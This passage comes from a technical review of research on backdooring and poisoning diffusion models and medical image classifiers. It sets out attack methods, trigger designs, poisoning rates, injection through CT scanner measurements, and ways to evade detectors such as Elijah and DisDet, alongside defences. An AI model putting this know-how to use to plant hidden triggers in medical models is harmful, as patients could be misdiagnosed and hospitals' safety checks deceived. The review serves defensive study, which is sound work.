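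MixBridge avoids much of this damage by training a separate network for each task and combining them. With all three backdoors, its attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time and its FID was 71.8. An added step that makes the backdoor networks harder to spot raised the FID to 85.9. On ImageNet, where the task was to fill in missing parts of photographs, the success rate was close to 100%.

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can poison the training data but does not control training. It targeted five super-resolution networks, none of them a diffusion model, trained on pairs of low- and high-resolution photographs from the DIV2K collection. In 10% of the pairs, the attack added a faint trigger to the low-resolution image and adjusted the high-resolution one so that its internal features resembled the target's. The attack succeeded between 81% and 90% of the time across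 networks and test sets. On one network, the success rate was 68.4% with 5% of the pairs poisoned and 91.0% with 20%.

An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier found features of the target in the output. The networks did not reproduce the whole target picture. The changes to the large images were less well hidden than the trigger. The altered images had an SSIM of 0.69 with the originals, so anyone who had the originals could detect the changes by comparing them.

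Most diffusion anomaly detectors train on single healthy scans, so an attacker has no output image to alter. Others, such as those of Bi and colleagues and Lawry Aguila and colleagues, train on pairs of scans with and without a synthetic lesion. If an insider contributed healthy scans with a trigger, the developer's software would add lesions to those scans too, and the network would learn to remove lesions even when the trigger was present, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. To plant a backdoor like BadSR's, the attacker would have to alter the finished pairs so that the output kept the lesion whenever the input contained the trigger.

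## Experiments in which a poisoned generator contaminates other models

A backdoored diffusion model can also do harm without processing a patient's scan. Hospitals and companies short of training data can use a diffusion model to generate synthetic scans. If the generator puts a trigger into some of these scans, a diagnostic model trained on them may learn to respond to the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's own training data, and needs access to a patient's scan only when using the trigger.

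Researchers already share medical generators in a way that could let a poisoned one contaminate other models. *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images* (2023) trained segmentation networks on synthetic scans from a diffusion model and four GANs, an older type of generator. These networks performed slightly worse than ones trained on real scans. The researchers put the generators and synthetic images on a data hub for others to use. However, all the attacks described below used photographs.

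### Poisoning only the generator's training data

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested whether an attacker could poison a generator without changing the training loss or the sampler. As in BadNets, they added a trigger to images from several classes and relabelled those images as one target class. They then trained the diffusion model as usual. One of their datasets was ImageNette, which has ten classes of photographs, and the target prompt was "A photo of a garbage truck".

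With 10% of the training images poisoned, 26.1% of the images generated from that prompt were normal, 54% contained the trigger but no garbage truck, and 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger on it. The last result is odd because no real photograph of a garbage truck in the training set contained the trigger. For other prompts, image quality was about the same as for a clean model.

In total, 73.4% of the images generated from the target prompt contained the trigger. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification because the trigger was more common in the output than in the training data. Poisoned images were 10% of the whole training set, but if ImageNette's classes are equal in size, they made up about half of the training images with the target prompt. For that prompt, the trigger therefore became only about one and a half times as common.

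The backdoor often weakened when Pan and colleagues trained a classifier on the generated images. At a 5% poison rate on ImageNette, one trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time against a classifier trained on the poisoned photographs, but 55.6% of the time against one trained on the generator's output. At a 1% rate, its success fell from 87.1% to 0.7%. A different trigger held up better on photographs from 15 classes of another collection, Caltech-256, succeeding 64.8% of the time at the 5% poison rate.

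The low success at 1% probably comes from the labels, since most of the generated images with a trigger matched their prompt at that rate. A classifier can recognise a garbage truck from the truck itself, so it does not need to rely on the trigger. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest using a poisoned generator as a defence, to turn mislabelled data into correctly labelled data. They also found that existing detectors of poisoned images worked better on the generated images than on the original training set, though in some tests the gain was tiny.

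*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that poisoned language models rarely put the poisoned content into the synthetic text they generate, so a model trained on that text is unlikely to be affected unless the attacker designs the poison to spread.

### Triggers in the control image

Some generators take an image as a guide, such as an outline of what the picture should contain. ControlNet is an add-on network that uses this guide to steer a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. Oh and Gonsalves trained a ControlNet on abdominal CT scans to generate slices containing the organs named in a prompt.

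Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNets by altering only the training data. They placed a small logo in the corner of some photographs, recomputed the edge maps that served as guides, and paired those maps with an explicit picture. With 10 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000, the trigger worked 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the photographs and the version of Stable Diffusion. Success did not rise steadily with the poison rate, and in one case it fell from 98% at a 1% rate to 74% at 5%. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, but a drop that large suggests results also vary between training runs.

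The trigger has to be in the guide, so an attacker would need to tamper with the outlines that a hospital uses to generate scans. Success also depended on how strongly the guide steered the model, and the backdoor rarely activated below 40% of the normal strength. Lapid and Dubin did not train a second model on the output. Their fixed target would be useless for contaminating one, because a developer would notice explicit pictures among the scans.

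### Triggers that survive with correct labels

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, avoided the labelling problem with clean-label attacks, adding the trigger only to images of the target class. A diffusion model trained on this data learned the trigger as part of that class, so ordinary prompts for the class produced correctly labelled images containing the trigger. The team then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The attack succeeded if the classifier assigned images with the trigger to the target class, regardless of their true class.

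The table compares this with adding the trigger directly to the classifier's training images. The generator was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The percentages in the headings are the share of the classifier's training images that contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Direct poisoning, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Direct poisoning, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
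| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The generator reproduced SIG, a simple wave pattern, well, but lost some of the finer detail that Narcissus and COMBAT depend on. To reach the 5% rate, the attacker had to put the trigger on every image of the target class in the generator's training set. That would be hard for someone who contributes a few scans to a large collection, but easier for a hospital that supplies all the scans of a rare disease.

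Although the synthetic images were harmful, they raised the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 93.8% to at least 94.1%, whichever trigger was used. A developer who judged the generator by whether it improved the classifier would have kept it.

Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on larger photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning with the COMBAT trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5%. Both denoising and Stable Diffusion's image compression tend to smooth out a faint pattern. The researchers replaced COMBAT's separate pattern for each image with one shared pattern that survives blurring, and added loss terms that kept the trigger in the target class and out of the others. These changes raised the success rate to 46.5%. But the trigger in the test images was 2.5 times as strong as the one used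 to poison the generator, so this figure probably overstates how well the attack works.

### Backdoors that activate without an accomplice

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Eidolon. The attacker alters Stable Diffusion so that a trigger word in a prompt produces the wrong kind of image with a small pattern on it. The victim types the trigger unknowingly, and it can be a common misspelling. If someone asks for a "ct" instead of a "cat", the model might draw a dog with the pattern, and the image then enters the training set labelled as a cat. A classifier trained on such images learns to label anything with the pattern as a cat.

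The attack needed few of these mistakes. Al Nahian and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier on them together with a small set of real photographs:

| Prompts containing the trigger word | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50.3% | 83.1% |
| 1% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| 2% | 94.2% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 82.9% |

At the lowest rate, about 50 of the 10,000 synthetic images would have contained the pattern. But even 0.5% may be more than accidental misspellings would produce. Al Nahian and colleagues cite about 3 errors per 100 words. If each prompt names one of ten classes, people would misspell the target class in about 0.3% of prompts, and not always in the way the attacker chose. The attacker can instead use a correctly spelled word that appears mostly in captions of the target class. This worked about as well in their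 tests.

A simple label check did not stop the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues designed the pattern to make an image-recognition model classify images as the target class, and 97.2% of the triggered images passed a check by a different model, compared with only 0.5% with a plain pattern. A person would do better than the software, because the picture still looks like a dog.

Al Nahian and colleagues also tried purifying each test image with a clean diffusion model before classification. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 52.6%. They used the defence's default settings, so better tuning might reduce this loss of accuracy. They suggest that classifiers trained on few real images are especially sensitive to the distortion that purification adds.

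TEMPO-Diffusion, the attack by Aiken and colleagues, trains the generator to respond to a tiny pattern in the noise during part of the denoising process. Ordinary noise sometimes activates the backdoor, so the attack needs neither a trigger word nor control of the starting noise. On German traffic signs, a pattern of 4 × 4 pixels activated the backdoor in about 15% of images of the chosen class, and one of 8 × 8 pixels in about 1%. Other classes were almost unaffected.

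When the backdoor activated, the generator added a magenta square to the image. In one version of the attack, the image otherwise matched the requested class, so its label was correct. In a second, the image showed a different class chosen by the attacker, and in a third it could show any class. Aiken and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic images and measured how often the square caused the intended error. Each cell gives the result with the DDPM sampler, then with DDIM.

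| Images | Correct label | Wrong label, one class shown | Wrong label, any class shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% / 49.2% | 90.6% / 69.7% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| German traffic signs | 28.4% / 17.6% | 80.3% / 98.5% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
| North American traffic signs | 64.4% / 28.6% | 100% / 53.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points with DDPM and 4.7 with DDIM. On CIFAR-10, the correct-label attack needed little contamination, as the backdoor activated in only 8.8% of the 5,000 synthetic images of one class, or about 440 of the 50,000 images in total. The same attack was much weaker on traffic signs, perhaps because signs are easy to recognise without the square.

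The version that showed one class was meant to affect only one kind of image, but the square also caused errors in others. Aiken and colleagues chose a bright square so that software could count it easily, and say a real attacker could use something subtler. They did not test whether a subtler mark would spread as well.

They tested one defence, Elijah, which searches a suspect generator for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. At its original settings, it failed in all 15 attempts on CIFAR-10 but succeeded in all 15 on the German signs. An attempt counted as a success if the recovered pattern only activated the backdoor more often than ordinary noise did, so someone would still have to look through many generated images to recognise the problem.

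### Would the contamination spread through medical scans?

A pattern that takes up a noticeable part of a tiny CIFAR-10 image may be harder to carry over in a detailed scan. Lu and colleagues' results on 256 × 256 photographs also suggest this. With a generator trained from scratch, SIG succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for direct poisoning. Their blur-resistant version of COMBAT succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for direct poisoning. The models in these tests sorted ordinary colour photographs into classes that look very different from each other, whereas a diagnostic model often has to detect a small change in otherwise similar tissue.

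Medical generators often copy their training data, which may make them more likely than other generators to pass on a trigger. *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images* found that many of the diffusion model's images, but not the GANs', were very similar to a training image. A generator that copies a scan would probably copy any trigger in it. Developers who discard near-copies to protect patients' privacy might also remove some triggers, but not a pattern that the generator has learned to add to new images.

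Eidolon depends on text prompts, which many medical generators do not accept. A hospital that inserts disease names into a fixed template would also avoid accidental misspellings, although a common medical word could still serve as a trigger. The other attacks can work with a class label. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) points out that there is no published evidence on whether these backdoors spread from flow-based generators, related models that learn a continuous path from noise to image.

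Hospitals might check synthetic scans more carefully than the researchers in these experiments checked photographs. A radiologist could catch a scan that shows a tumour but is labelled "healthy", so reviewing enough scans would stop an attack like Eidolon. A correctly labelled scan with a faint pattern would probably pass review. None of these experiments measured how well radiologists detect either kind. In *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, a medical experiment without a diffusion model, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic MRI into the training data for a tumour segmentation network.

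A poisoned generator might not need a trigger to contaminate an anomaly detector. Suppose a developer doubles a set of healthy scans by adding synthetic ones, a few of which contain a particular lesion. In the earlier calculation, an ideal denoiser at ᾱ = 0.5 copied a lesion that appeared in 0.1% of its training scans. The generator would have to put the lesion in only 0.2% of its output to reach that share. A reviewer who looked at 100 of the synthetic scans would have about an 18% chance of seeing one with the lesion. Nobody appears to have tested this with a real network.

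## Poisoning and backdoor experiments on medical images

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment on poisoning or backdooring a diffusion-based medical anomaly detector. The closest experiments are BadSAD, in which Cheng and colleagues attacked a different kind of detector, and the contamination test by Moradi and Paynabar, which used a diffusion detector but no medical images.

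Researchers have attacked several other kinds of model that process medical images, including classifiers, image generators and a network that converts MRI scans to CT. Their results are good evidence that poisoned medical data can corrupt a model, but weaker evidence about diffusion detectors, which learn a different task and have no disease labels to falsify.

### Diseased scans in "healthy" training sets

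The most relevant medical experiments tested anomaly detectors but involved no attacker. Behrendt and colleagues found that their autoencoder became less accurate as they added tumour scans to its healthy training set. They also tried to remove the contamination during training by discarding scans that the model reconstructed unusually badly. This caught mislabelled scans and reduced the damage. It would probably miss a healthy scan with a faint trigger, because the model should reconstruct that scan about as well as any other.

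Results on chest X-rays are more reassuring. *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes SimSID, a detector that redraws each patch of an X-ray using the patches around it. The paper tested SimSID on CheXpert and COVIDx, a collection of X-rays from people with and without COVID-19, and varied the share of disease-free training images from 100% down to 50%. SimSID matched or beat four other detectors, and the paper describes its results as robust even at 50%. One of the other detectors did better with contaminated training data than with clean data, but its results fluctuated considerably, so chance may account for some of the differences.

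SimSID's design may explain its resistance. If one neighbouring patch is diseased, the others contribute more to the redrawing, and most patches in the training set are normal even when half of the X-rays are abnormal. A diffusion detector usually lacks this protection because it redraws a lesion from a noised copy of the lesion itself. Detectors that mask a region and fill it in, such as AutoDDPM, might be partly protected.

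Neither experiment is a good guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker could plant the same lesion many times, whereas accidental contamination adds different lesions from different patients.

Poor synthetic scans can also contaminate a training set. In *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, Li and colleagues trained U-Nets to outline brain tumours, using real scans from 150 BraTS patients and 150 synthetic scans generated by a GAN. Despite the paper's title, they planted no trigger and did not design the synthetic scans to do harm.

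| Synthetic share of training data | Dice score on real scans | Share of tumour pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 | 91.4% |
| 17% | 0.865 | 87.9% |
| 33% | 0.894 | 91.9% |
| 50% | 0.857 | 92.9% |
| 67% | 0.815 | 83.3% |
| 83% | 0.747 | 75.8% |

The decline was not steady, and the network trained on one-third synthetic data did as well as the one trained only on real scans. Some of the later decline may come from a shortage of real data. With only 150 synthetic scans available, a training set that was 83% synthetic could have held at most 30 real scans. Pixel accuracy barely showed the decline, falling from 99.8% with no synthetic data to 99.7% with the most, because nearly all pixels in a brain scan are not tumour.

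### Triggers in diagnostic classifiers

Deliberate triggers easily fool classifiers. *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) tested three kinds of trigger, each at a poison rate of about 10%. For two of them, the attackers added the trigger to brain MRI slices with no visible tumour and labelled those slices as tumours.

The first trigger changed every black background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference too small to see. It made three types of network predict a tumour every time. The second shifted the image's pixels slightly in a smooth random pattern and succeeded 96% of the time.

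The third attack used pen marks already present in the images. Doctors sometimes draw on a patient's skin near a lesion, and ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, contains many images with these marks. Nikulins and colleagues found 335 such images, 294 of them showing benign lesions, and labelled all 335 malignant. They made up 10% of the malignant class, or 5% of all the images. The classifier then labelled 96% of benign lesions with pen marks as malignant, while its overall test accuracy was 95%.

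All three triggers caused false alarms, which Nikulins and colleagues suggest someone could use for insurance fraud. Reversing the labels might make a classifier miss disease, but they did not test this. Judging by the BadSAD comparison, an attacker targeting a diffusion detector would probably have to put diseased scans in the healthy set instead of reversing labels.

An attacker must find a way to get the trigger into the patient's scan. *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) proposes adding it inside the CT scanner. A scanner records X-ray measurements from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from them. A pattern added to the measurements spreads across the reconstructed image, so a simple patch can leave obvious streaks.

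They therefore calculated which measurements mattered most to the reconstruction and to the diagnosis, and used this to design a trigger that did little visible damage. They tested it on CT scans from 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 people without it:

| Trigger added to the measurements | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | SSIM of the reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch, as in BadNets | 98.1% | 99.5% | 0.618 |
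| Designed only to change the diagnosis | 100% | 99.8% | 0.047 |
| Designed to preserve the image as well | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.979 |

The attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time when the trigger was a tenth as strong as in the main test, but 97.9% of the time when it was three-tenths as strong.

Yang and colleagues argue that a hacker needs access only to the scanner, but they also trained the classifier on poisoned data, so someone must still corrupt the model. They do not report the poisoning rate. They also split the data by image rather than by patient, so slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the accuracy.

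Even so, the attack would bypass some safeguards. If the trigger enters before reconstruction, the hospital has no clean copy of the scan to compare with the altered one. A digital signature added to the finished image would authenticate the trigger as part of the image. A diffusion detector would receive such a scan like any other, although the noise it adds might weaken the trigger before the scan reaches the network.

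### Backdoors in shared medical models

Hospitals increasingly adapt large pretrained models, known as foundation models, to their own tasks. One such model, MedCLIP, learns to match chest X-rays with written descriptions, and can then diagnose an X-ray by finding the description that fits it best. Because data is scarce, its training pairs an X-ray of a disease with any text about that disease, not just the original report. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* that one wrong label therefore produces many wrong pairs.

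One attack on MedCLIP added a trigger to some X-rays, gave them the wrong label and fine-tuned the model on the result. A stronger version first altered the model so that it represented X-rays with the trigger very differently from X-rays without it. With a white patch covering about 2% of the image, placed at the bottom, the stronger version succeeded more than 99% of the time on COVIDx. On a second dataset, a black patch in a dark corner succeeded 63% of the time with one type of network and 47% with another, in a two-class test where guessing would give about 50%. A faint change spread across the whole image succeeded at least 99% of the time on both datasets.

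It is unclear how much poisoning this took, because Jin and colleagues give the share of mislabelled data as 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the results and 5% in the conclusion. Their appendix lists settings from 0.05 to 0.2, which their algorithm uses as proportions, so the real rates were probably 5% to 20%. The white patch needed the highest setting. The paper therefore does not establish that a few mislabelled scans in ten thousand are enough.

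The team could also damage the model without using any wrong labels. When they altered only how the model represented X-rays with a trigger, its accuracy on a ten-class test stayed at about 54% on clean images but fell to 21% with the patch and 13% with the fainter trigger. This version requires control over training, so a model's publisher could carry it out, but someone who only contributes scans could not.

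In *BAPLe*, also from MICCAI 2024, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues attack prompt learning, which adapts a model by training a short list of numbers that is fed in alongside the text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They imagine a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside company and gets back a prompt tailored to its task. The company can train a backdoor into the prompt, and the hospital would not detect it by comparing the model's weights with the official release.

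The trigger was a small patch combined with noise too faint to see. The attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time across four medical foundation models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. Accuracy on clean images was usually close to that of a prompt without the backdoor, but in one test it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%.

Hanif and colleagues report that the attack needed very few poisoned images, using 8 out of 288 for a task with nine classes of colon tissue. They call this a 5% poisoning rate, although it is 2.8%. In a separate test on the same task, attack success rose from 59% at a stated poisoning rate of 1% to 95% at 3%. Most diffusion detectors do not use text prompts, so the method would not transfer to them directly. But a company that adapts a diffusion detector to a hospital's scanner would be in a similar position of trust.

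### One corrupt hospital in a federated network

Federated learning lets an attacker poison a shared model from inside one hospital. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2023) divided a dataset among four simulated hospitals that jointly trained a GAN. One hospital added a patch to every one of its images but otherwise followed the training protocol. The experiments used 3,297 skin photographs and 5,856 chest X-rays, and the patch covered between 0.4% and 6% of the image.

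The shared generator then produced distorted images with no diagnostic value. A patch 32 pixels wide increased the gap between real and generated skin images by 54%, on a standard measure of how different two images look to people. When there were more than 200 real images per class, a classifier trained on the real images and some of the corrupted skin images did worse than one trained on the real images alone.

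Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack, but it caused general degradation that did not depend on a trigger at test time. Their explanation for the damage applies only to GANs. A GAN trains its generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. At the corrupt hospital, the discriminator learned to detect the patch and stopped giving the generator useful feedback. The damage then spread when the server averaged the four generators. A diffusion model has no discriminator, so the same poisoning would more likely teach it to put the patch in some of its images.

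To stop the attack, the server monitored each hospital's training loss and reduced the influence of any hospital whose loss was repeatedly unusual. This largely restored image quality, whereas fine-tuning on clean images and an existing method for combining updates more safely did not. The defence requires most hospitals to be honest and the losses to be reported truthfully. It also requires the poisoning to cause an unusual loss, which a faint trigger in a diffusion model might not do.

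Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) ran the noise experiment mentioned in the first section on a U-Net that converts brain MRI into synthetic CT, which can spare radiotherapy patients a separate CT scan. Four centres trained the network over 20 rounds, using data from 15 patients at centre A, 14 at B, 21 at C and 29 at D. A fifth centre, E, took no part in training and tested the trained network on 23 patients.

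In each test, one centre replaced both its MRI and its CT images with the mixture

x_poisoned = (1−γ)·x + γ·n

where n is random noise with the same mean and spread as the original scan x. The share of noise, γ, was 10%, 50% or 100%. At 100%, nothing remained of the patient's anatomy.

Raggio and colleagues compared two ways of combining the centres' updates. The usual method averages them, giving more weight to centres with more data. The other takes the median of the centres' values for each parameter. With four centres, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, so one extreme value has little influence.

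The table shows the error at centre E in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Each cell gives the result for averaging, then for the median.

| Poisoned centre | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 / 109 | – | – |
| A (15 patients) | 111 / 111 | 122 / 116 | 192 / 115 |
| B (14 patients) | 104 / 108 | 117 / 115 | 223 / 111 |
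| C (21 patients) | 119 / 109 | 180 / 119 | 624 / 124 |
| D (29 patients) | 121 / 109 | 207 / 114 | 787 / 131 |

With averaging, pure noise from centre C or D made the network useless. The larger centres did more damage because their updates had more weight, and D alone supplied 37% of the training patients. The median prevented most of the harm, but when D submitted pure noise, the error at centre C was still about 127, compared with 98 for the median without poisoning.

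At 10% noise, the network still worked, and the median's advantage was less consistent. Raggio and colleagues suggest that this much noise may be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between scanners. In their full results, the median still had the lower error in 11 of 16 comparisons at this noise level, including all 8 in which centre C or D was poisoned. The 5 exceptions were all at centres where the median also did slightly worse without poisoning.

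Light poisoning is still hard to detect. With averaging, 10% noise from centre C or D raised the error at centre E by 11% to 13%. Without poisoning, the error ranged from 69 at centre D to 119 at centre B, so a rise of that size would not stand out. The resulting CT images could have plausible anatomy but slightly wrong brightness, which Raggio and colleagues warn could affect radiation dose calculations. Routine checks of whether the anatomy looks right might not catch the brightness error.

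The median may also conflict with secure aggregation, a privacy safeguard that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, because a server cannot calculate a median from the sum alone. In the same experiments, the server could infer whether a particular patient's scans were in a centre's training data with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Secure aggregation reduced the AUROC to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues recommend both defences but tested them separately.

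These results probably apply in part to a federated diffusion detector, because the server would combine updates in the same way. However, noise is a crude form of poisoning. A centre that planted a lesion or a faint trigger would send updates much closer to those of honest centres, so the median might not remove all of the attacker's influence. The experiment also had only four centres and never more than one attacker.

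### What medical images change for an attacker

Medical scans resemble one another much more than ordinary photographs do. Software crops and aligns brain slices in the same way, and the background is uniformly black. Nikulins and colleagues argue that this makes triggers easier to learn, which would explain why such a tiny change to the background always worked.

The same trigger would probably do little to a diffusion detector. If the original pixel scale ran from 0 to 255, a change from 0 to 1 is about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over 5,000 background pixels at ᾱ = 0.5, the trigger would stand out from the added noise by only about 0.6 standard deviations, far below the 3.3 needed in the earlier worked example. Nikulins and colleagues warn that rescaling the scan's intensities could also erase the trigger. The risk is greater for the Behrendt group's conditioned detector, whose encoder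 receives the scan without noise.

Visible marks are more of a concern. Skin photographs contain pen marks, rulers, date stamps and dark borders, and Jin and colleagues show chest X-rays with patches that look like artificial triggers. Staff are used to such marks and would have little reason to question them. The marks are also bright enough to survive a lot of noise. A mark of 200 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 1 would stand out by about 4.7 standard deviations even at ᾱ = 0.1.

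In the earlier example, that much noise protected the detector against a lesion planted in 0.1% of the training scans. If the planted scans also had this mark and the healthy ones did not, the ideal denoiser would favour copying the lesion by about 270 to 1 whenever the patient's scan had the mark. Without the mark, it would remove the lesion as usual. A real network might not connect a mark in the corner with a lesion elsewhere, unless it had attention layers or drew on a large area of the image. The mark would also have to be rare on healthy scans to distinguish the planted ones.

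A backdoor of this kind could arise by accident. If most of the undetected disease in a training set of supposedly healthy scans came from one hospital, and that hospital's scans had a distinctive mark, a detector might learn to treat lesions as normal in scans with the mark. Jin and Li similarly note, in work on classifiers, that many medical datasets already contain both trigger-like patches and wrong labels.

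Small datasets help the attacker in some ways. Abtahi and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, which they attribute to repeated exposure. A model that sees 250 poisoned images in each of 3 to 5 passes through the data gets 750 to 1,250 exposures. By that reasoning, an attacker would need fewer poisoned images if the model makes hundreds of passes through a small dataset. The 8 images in *BAPLe* also suggest that the number needed is not fixed.

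For a detector trained on a few hundred people, 250 poisoned scans would be most of the dataset. But 250 poisoned slices could come from just four scans, at the roughly 78 slices per scan used in the brain benchmark described in the first section. Slices from one person are very similar, however, so a network may learn less from them than from the same number of slices from different people.

Medical images are uniform, which also helps the defender. A short script could search a folder of brain slices, whose background should be exactly zero, and find every image with the background trigger that worked on all three classifiers. Cropping or masking everything outside the body, before training and again before diagnosis, would remove many marks, but not a pen mark on the skin or a pattern that entered through the scanner.

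## Experiments with defences

Researchers have tested defences that act on the training data, the input, the trained model or its output. The experiments in this section all used non-medical images, and most of the backdoors produced a fixed picture such as a cat or a hat. A backdoor in an anomaly detector would more likely return the patient's scan unchanged, so a hospital can't assume that these defences would detect it at the same rates.

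### Cleaning the training data

*DataElixir* (2023) describes a way to clean poisoned training data for image classifiers. The method repeatedly adds noise to each training image, removes it with a diffusion model, and has a classifier label the intermediate versions. If the label changes between versions, the image probably contained a trigger that the noise removed. The method then replaces the image with a purified version and assigns it a new label.

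This method would not help much with a set of healthy scans, because they all have the same label. It also needs a diffusion model that the defender can trust. If an attacker had backdoored that model with DIFF2, which makes purification preserve a trigger, the cleaned data could still contain the trigger.

A developer could also look for poison after training by checking images the model generates, where trigger amplification may make a trigger easier to spot.

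### Checking the input

The early attacks on generators added a fixed pattern to the starting noise, which measurably changes the noise. In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) count how often each range of pixel values occurs in the noise and compare the result with ordinary Gaussian noise. They flag an input if the difference is more than three standard deviations above the average difference between clean samples, so more than 99.8% of clean inputs should pass. The test takes little compute and needs no access to the model.

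In the version published in 2025, Sui and colleagues report that the test caught all the triggers from earlier attacks. They also defeated the test by training a trigger to keep the pixel values close to their normal distribution, then planting a backdoor that responds to it. Nearly 100% of inputs with this trigger passed. The test also ignores where each value is in the image, so rearranging the pixels of clean noise would not change the score.

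For an anomaly detector, this test is relevant only if someone has tampered with the noise, since it can't detect a trigger in the scan. Yu, Ding and colleagues make the same objection in *DADet* about generators guided by an input image, where an attacker can put the trigger in the image and leave the noise unchanged.

A 2025 method for image-guided diffusion models starts denoising several times from different noise, using the same input image as the guide each time. In the backdoor tests, it stopped after two sampling steps, at step 960 in a schedule that counts down from 1,000, and took the model's estimates of the finished image. It then multiplied a measure of how far the estimates were from the input image by a measure of how similar they were to each other. A backdoor with a fixed target raises both measures because every estimate begins to resemble the target.

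The effect is visible this early because the formula for the estimated clean image divides by √ᾱ_t. At step 960 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, √ᾱ_t is about 0.01, so a small change in the predicted noise becomes about a hundred times larger in the estimate.

The defender needs full access to the model, as well as 500 clean images to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues tested the method on models that fill in missing parts of photographs. The attacks were Invisible Backdoor (2024), which generates a faint trigger from each input image, and versions of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion with a visible trigger in the corner. At least 97% of the flagged inputs contained a trigger, and the method caught at least 99% of the inputs with triggers.

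Yu and colleagues also tried to evade their method with adversarial images, which mislead a model without needing a backdoor. They made the output more like the input image, but this weakened the attack, which was meant to change the image. An attacker who wants to hide a lesion would instead want the model to leave the scan unchanged. If the model copied the scan perfectly, the distance between output and input would be zero, giving the lowest possible score. The method would miss this backdoor because it flags only high scores.

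### Searching the model for a trigger

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, developed the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. It exploits the fact that, after BadDiffusion and similar attacks, adding the trigger r to the input shifts the network's average output by a fraction of r. The defender looks for a pattern τ that has the same effect by minimising

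‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λ·τ‖

where E is the average over random noise ε, T is the last noising step and λ is 0.5. The defender then adds τ to fresh noise and generates 16 images. If they are nearly identical and not very noisy, the model probably has a backdoor.

An and colleagues tested this on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. A classifier trained on clean models and models backdoored by other attacks was at least 98% accurate. When only clean models were available for comparison, and the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of them, detection rates were between 92% and 100%.

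To remove a backdoor, they fine-tuned the network until its output with τ matched the output of a frozen copy without τ. They also continued normal training on either 10% of the clean data or images generated by the suspect model, which worked equally well. The attack success rate fell by 96% to 100%. The FID (lower is better) rose by 3% on average, and by 25% with the two worst-affected samplers. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the success rate close to 100%.

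An and colleagues also report that they detected and completely removed the backdoor in BadDiffusion's inpainting model with almost no change in its inpainting ability, but they give no figures. This result is their most relevant for a detector that fills in a masked region, although the backdoor still had a fixed target.

They also tried to design backdoors that would survive their defence, but failed to implant any. UIBDiffusion, the later attack with a faint trigger by Han and colleagues, evaded both Elijah and TERD, a 2024 defence that also reconstructs the trigger. Elijah also failed against TEMPO-Diffusion on CIFAR-10 when run at its original settings.

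*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) instead searches for any pattern in the starting noise that makes the generated images more alike, as judged by a separate image-recognition network. Clean models also have such patterns, but these usually produce flat colours or random noise, so the method favours patterns whose output has a moderate amount of detail, as a real picture would. Without this criterion, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%.

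The paper compares its search with Elijah's. The first column of results below comes from An and colleagues' own tests.

| Backdoored models | Elijah, original paper | Elijah, tested in *Diff-Cleanse* | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, single target picture | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, mostly deterministic samplers | 100% | 62% | 97% |
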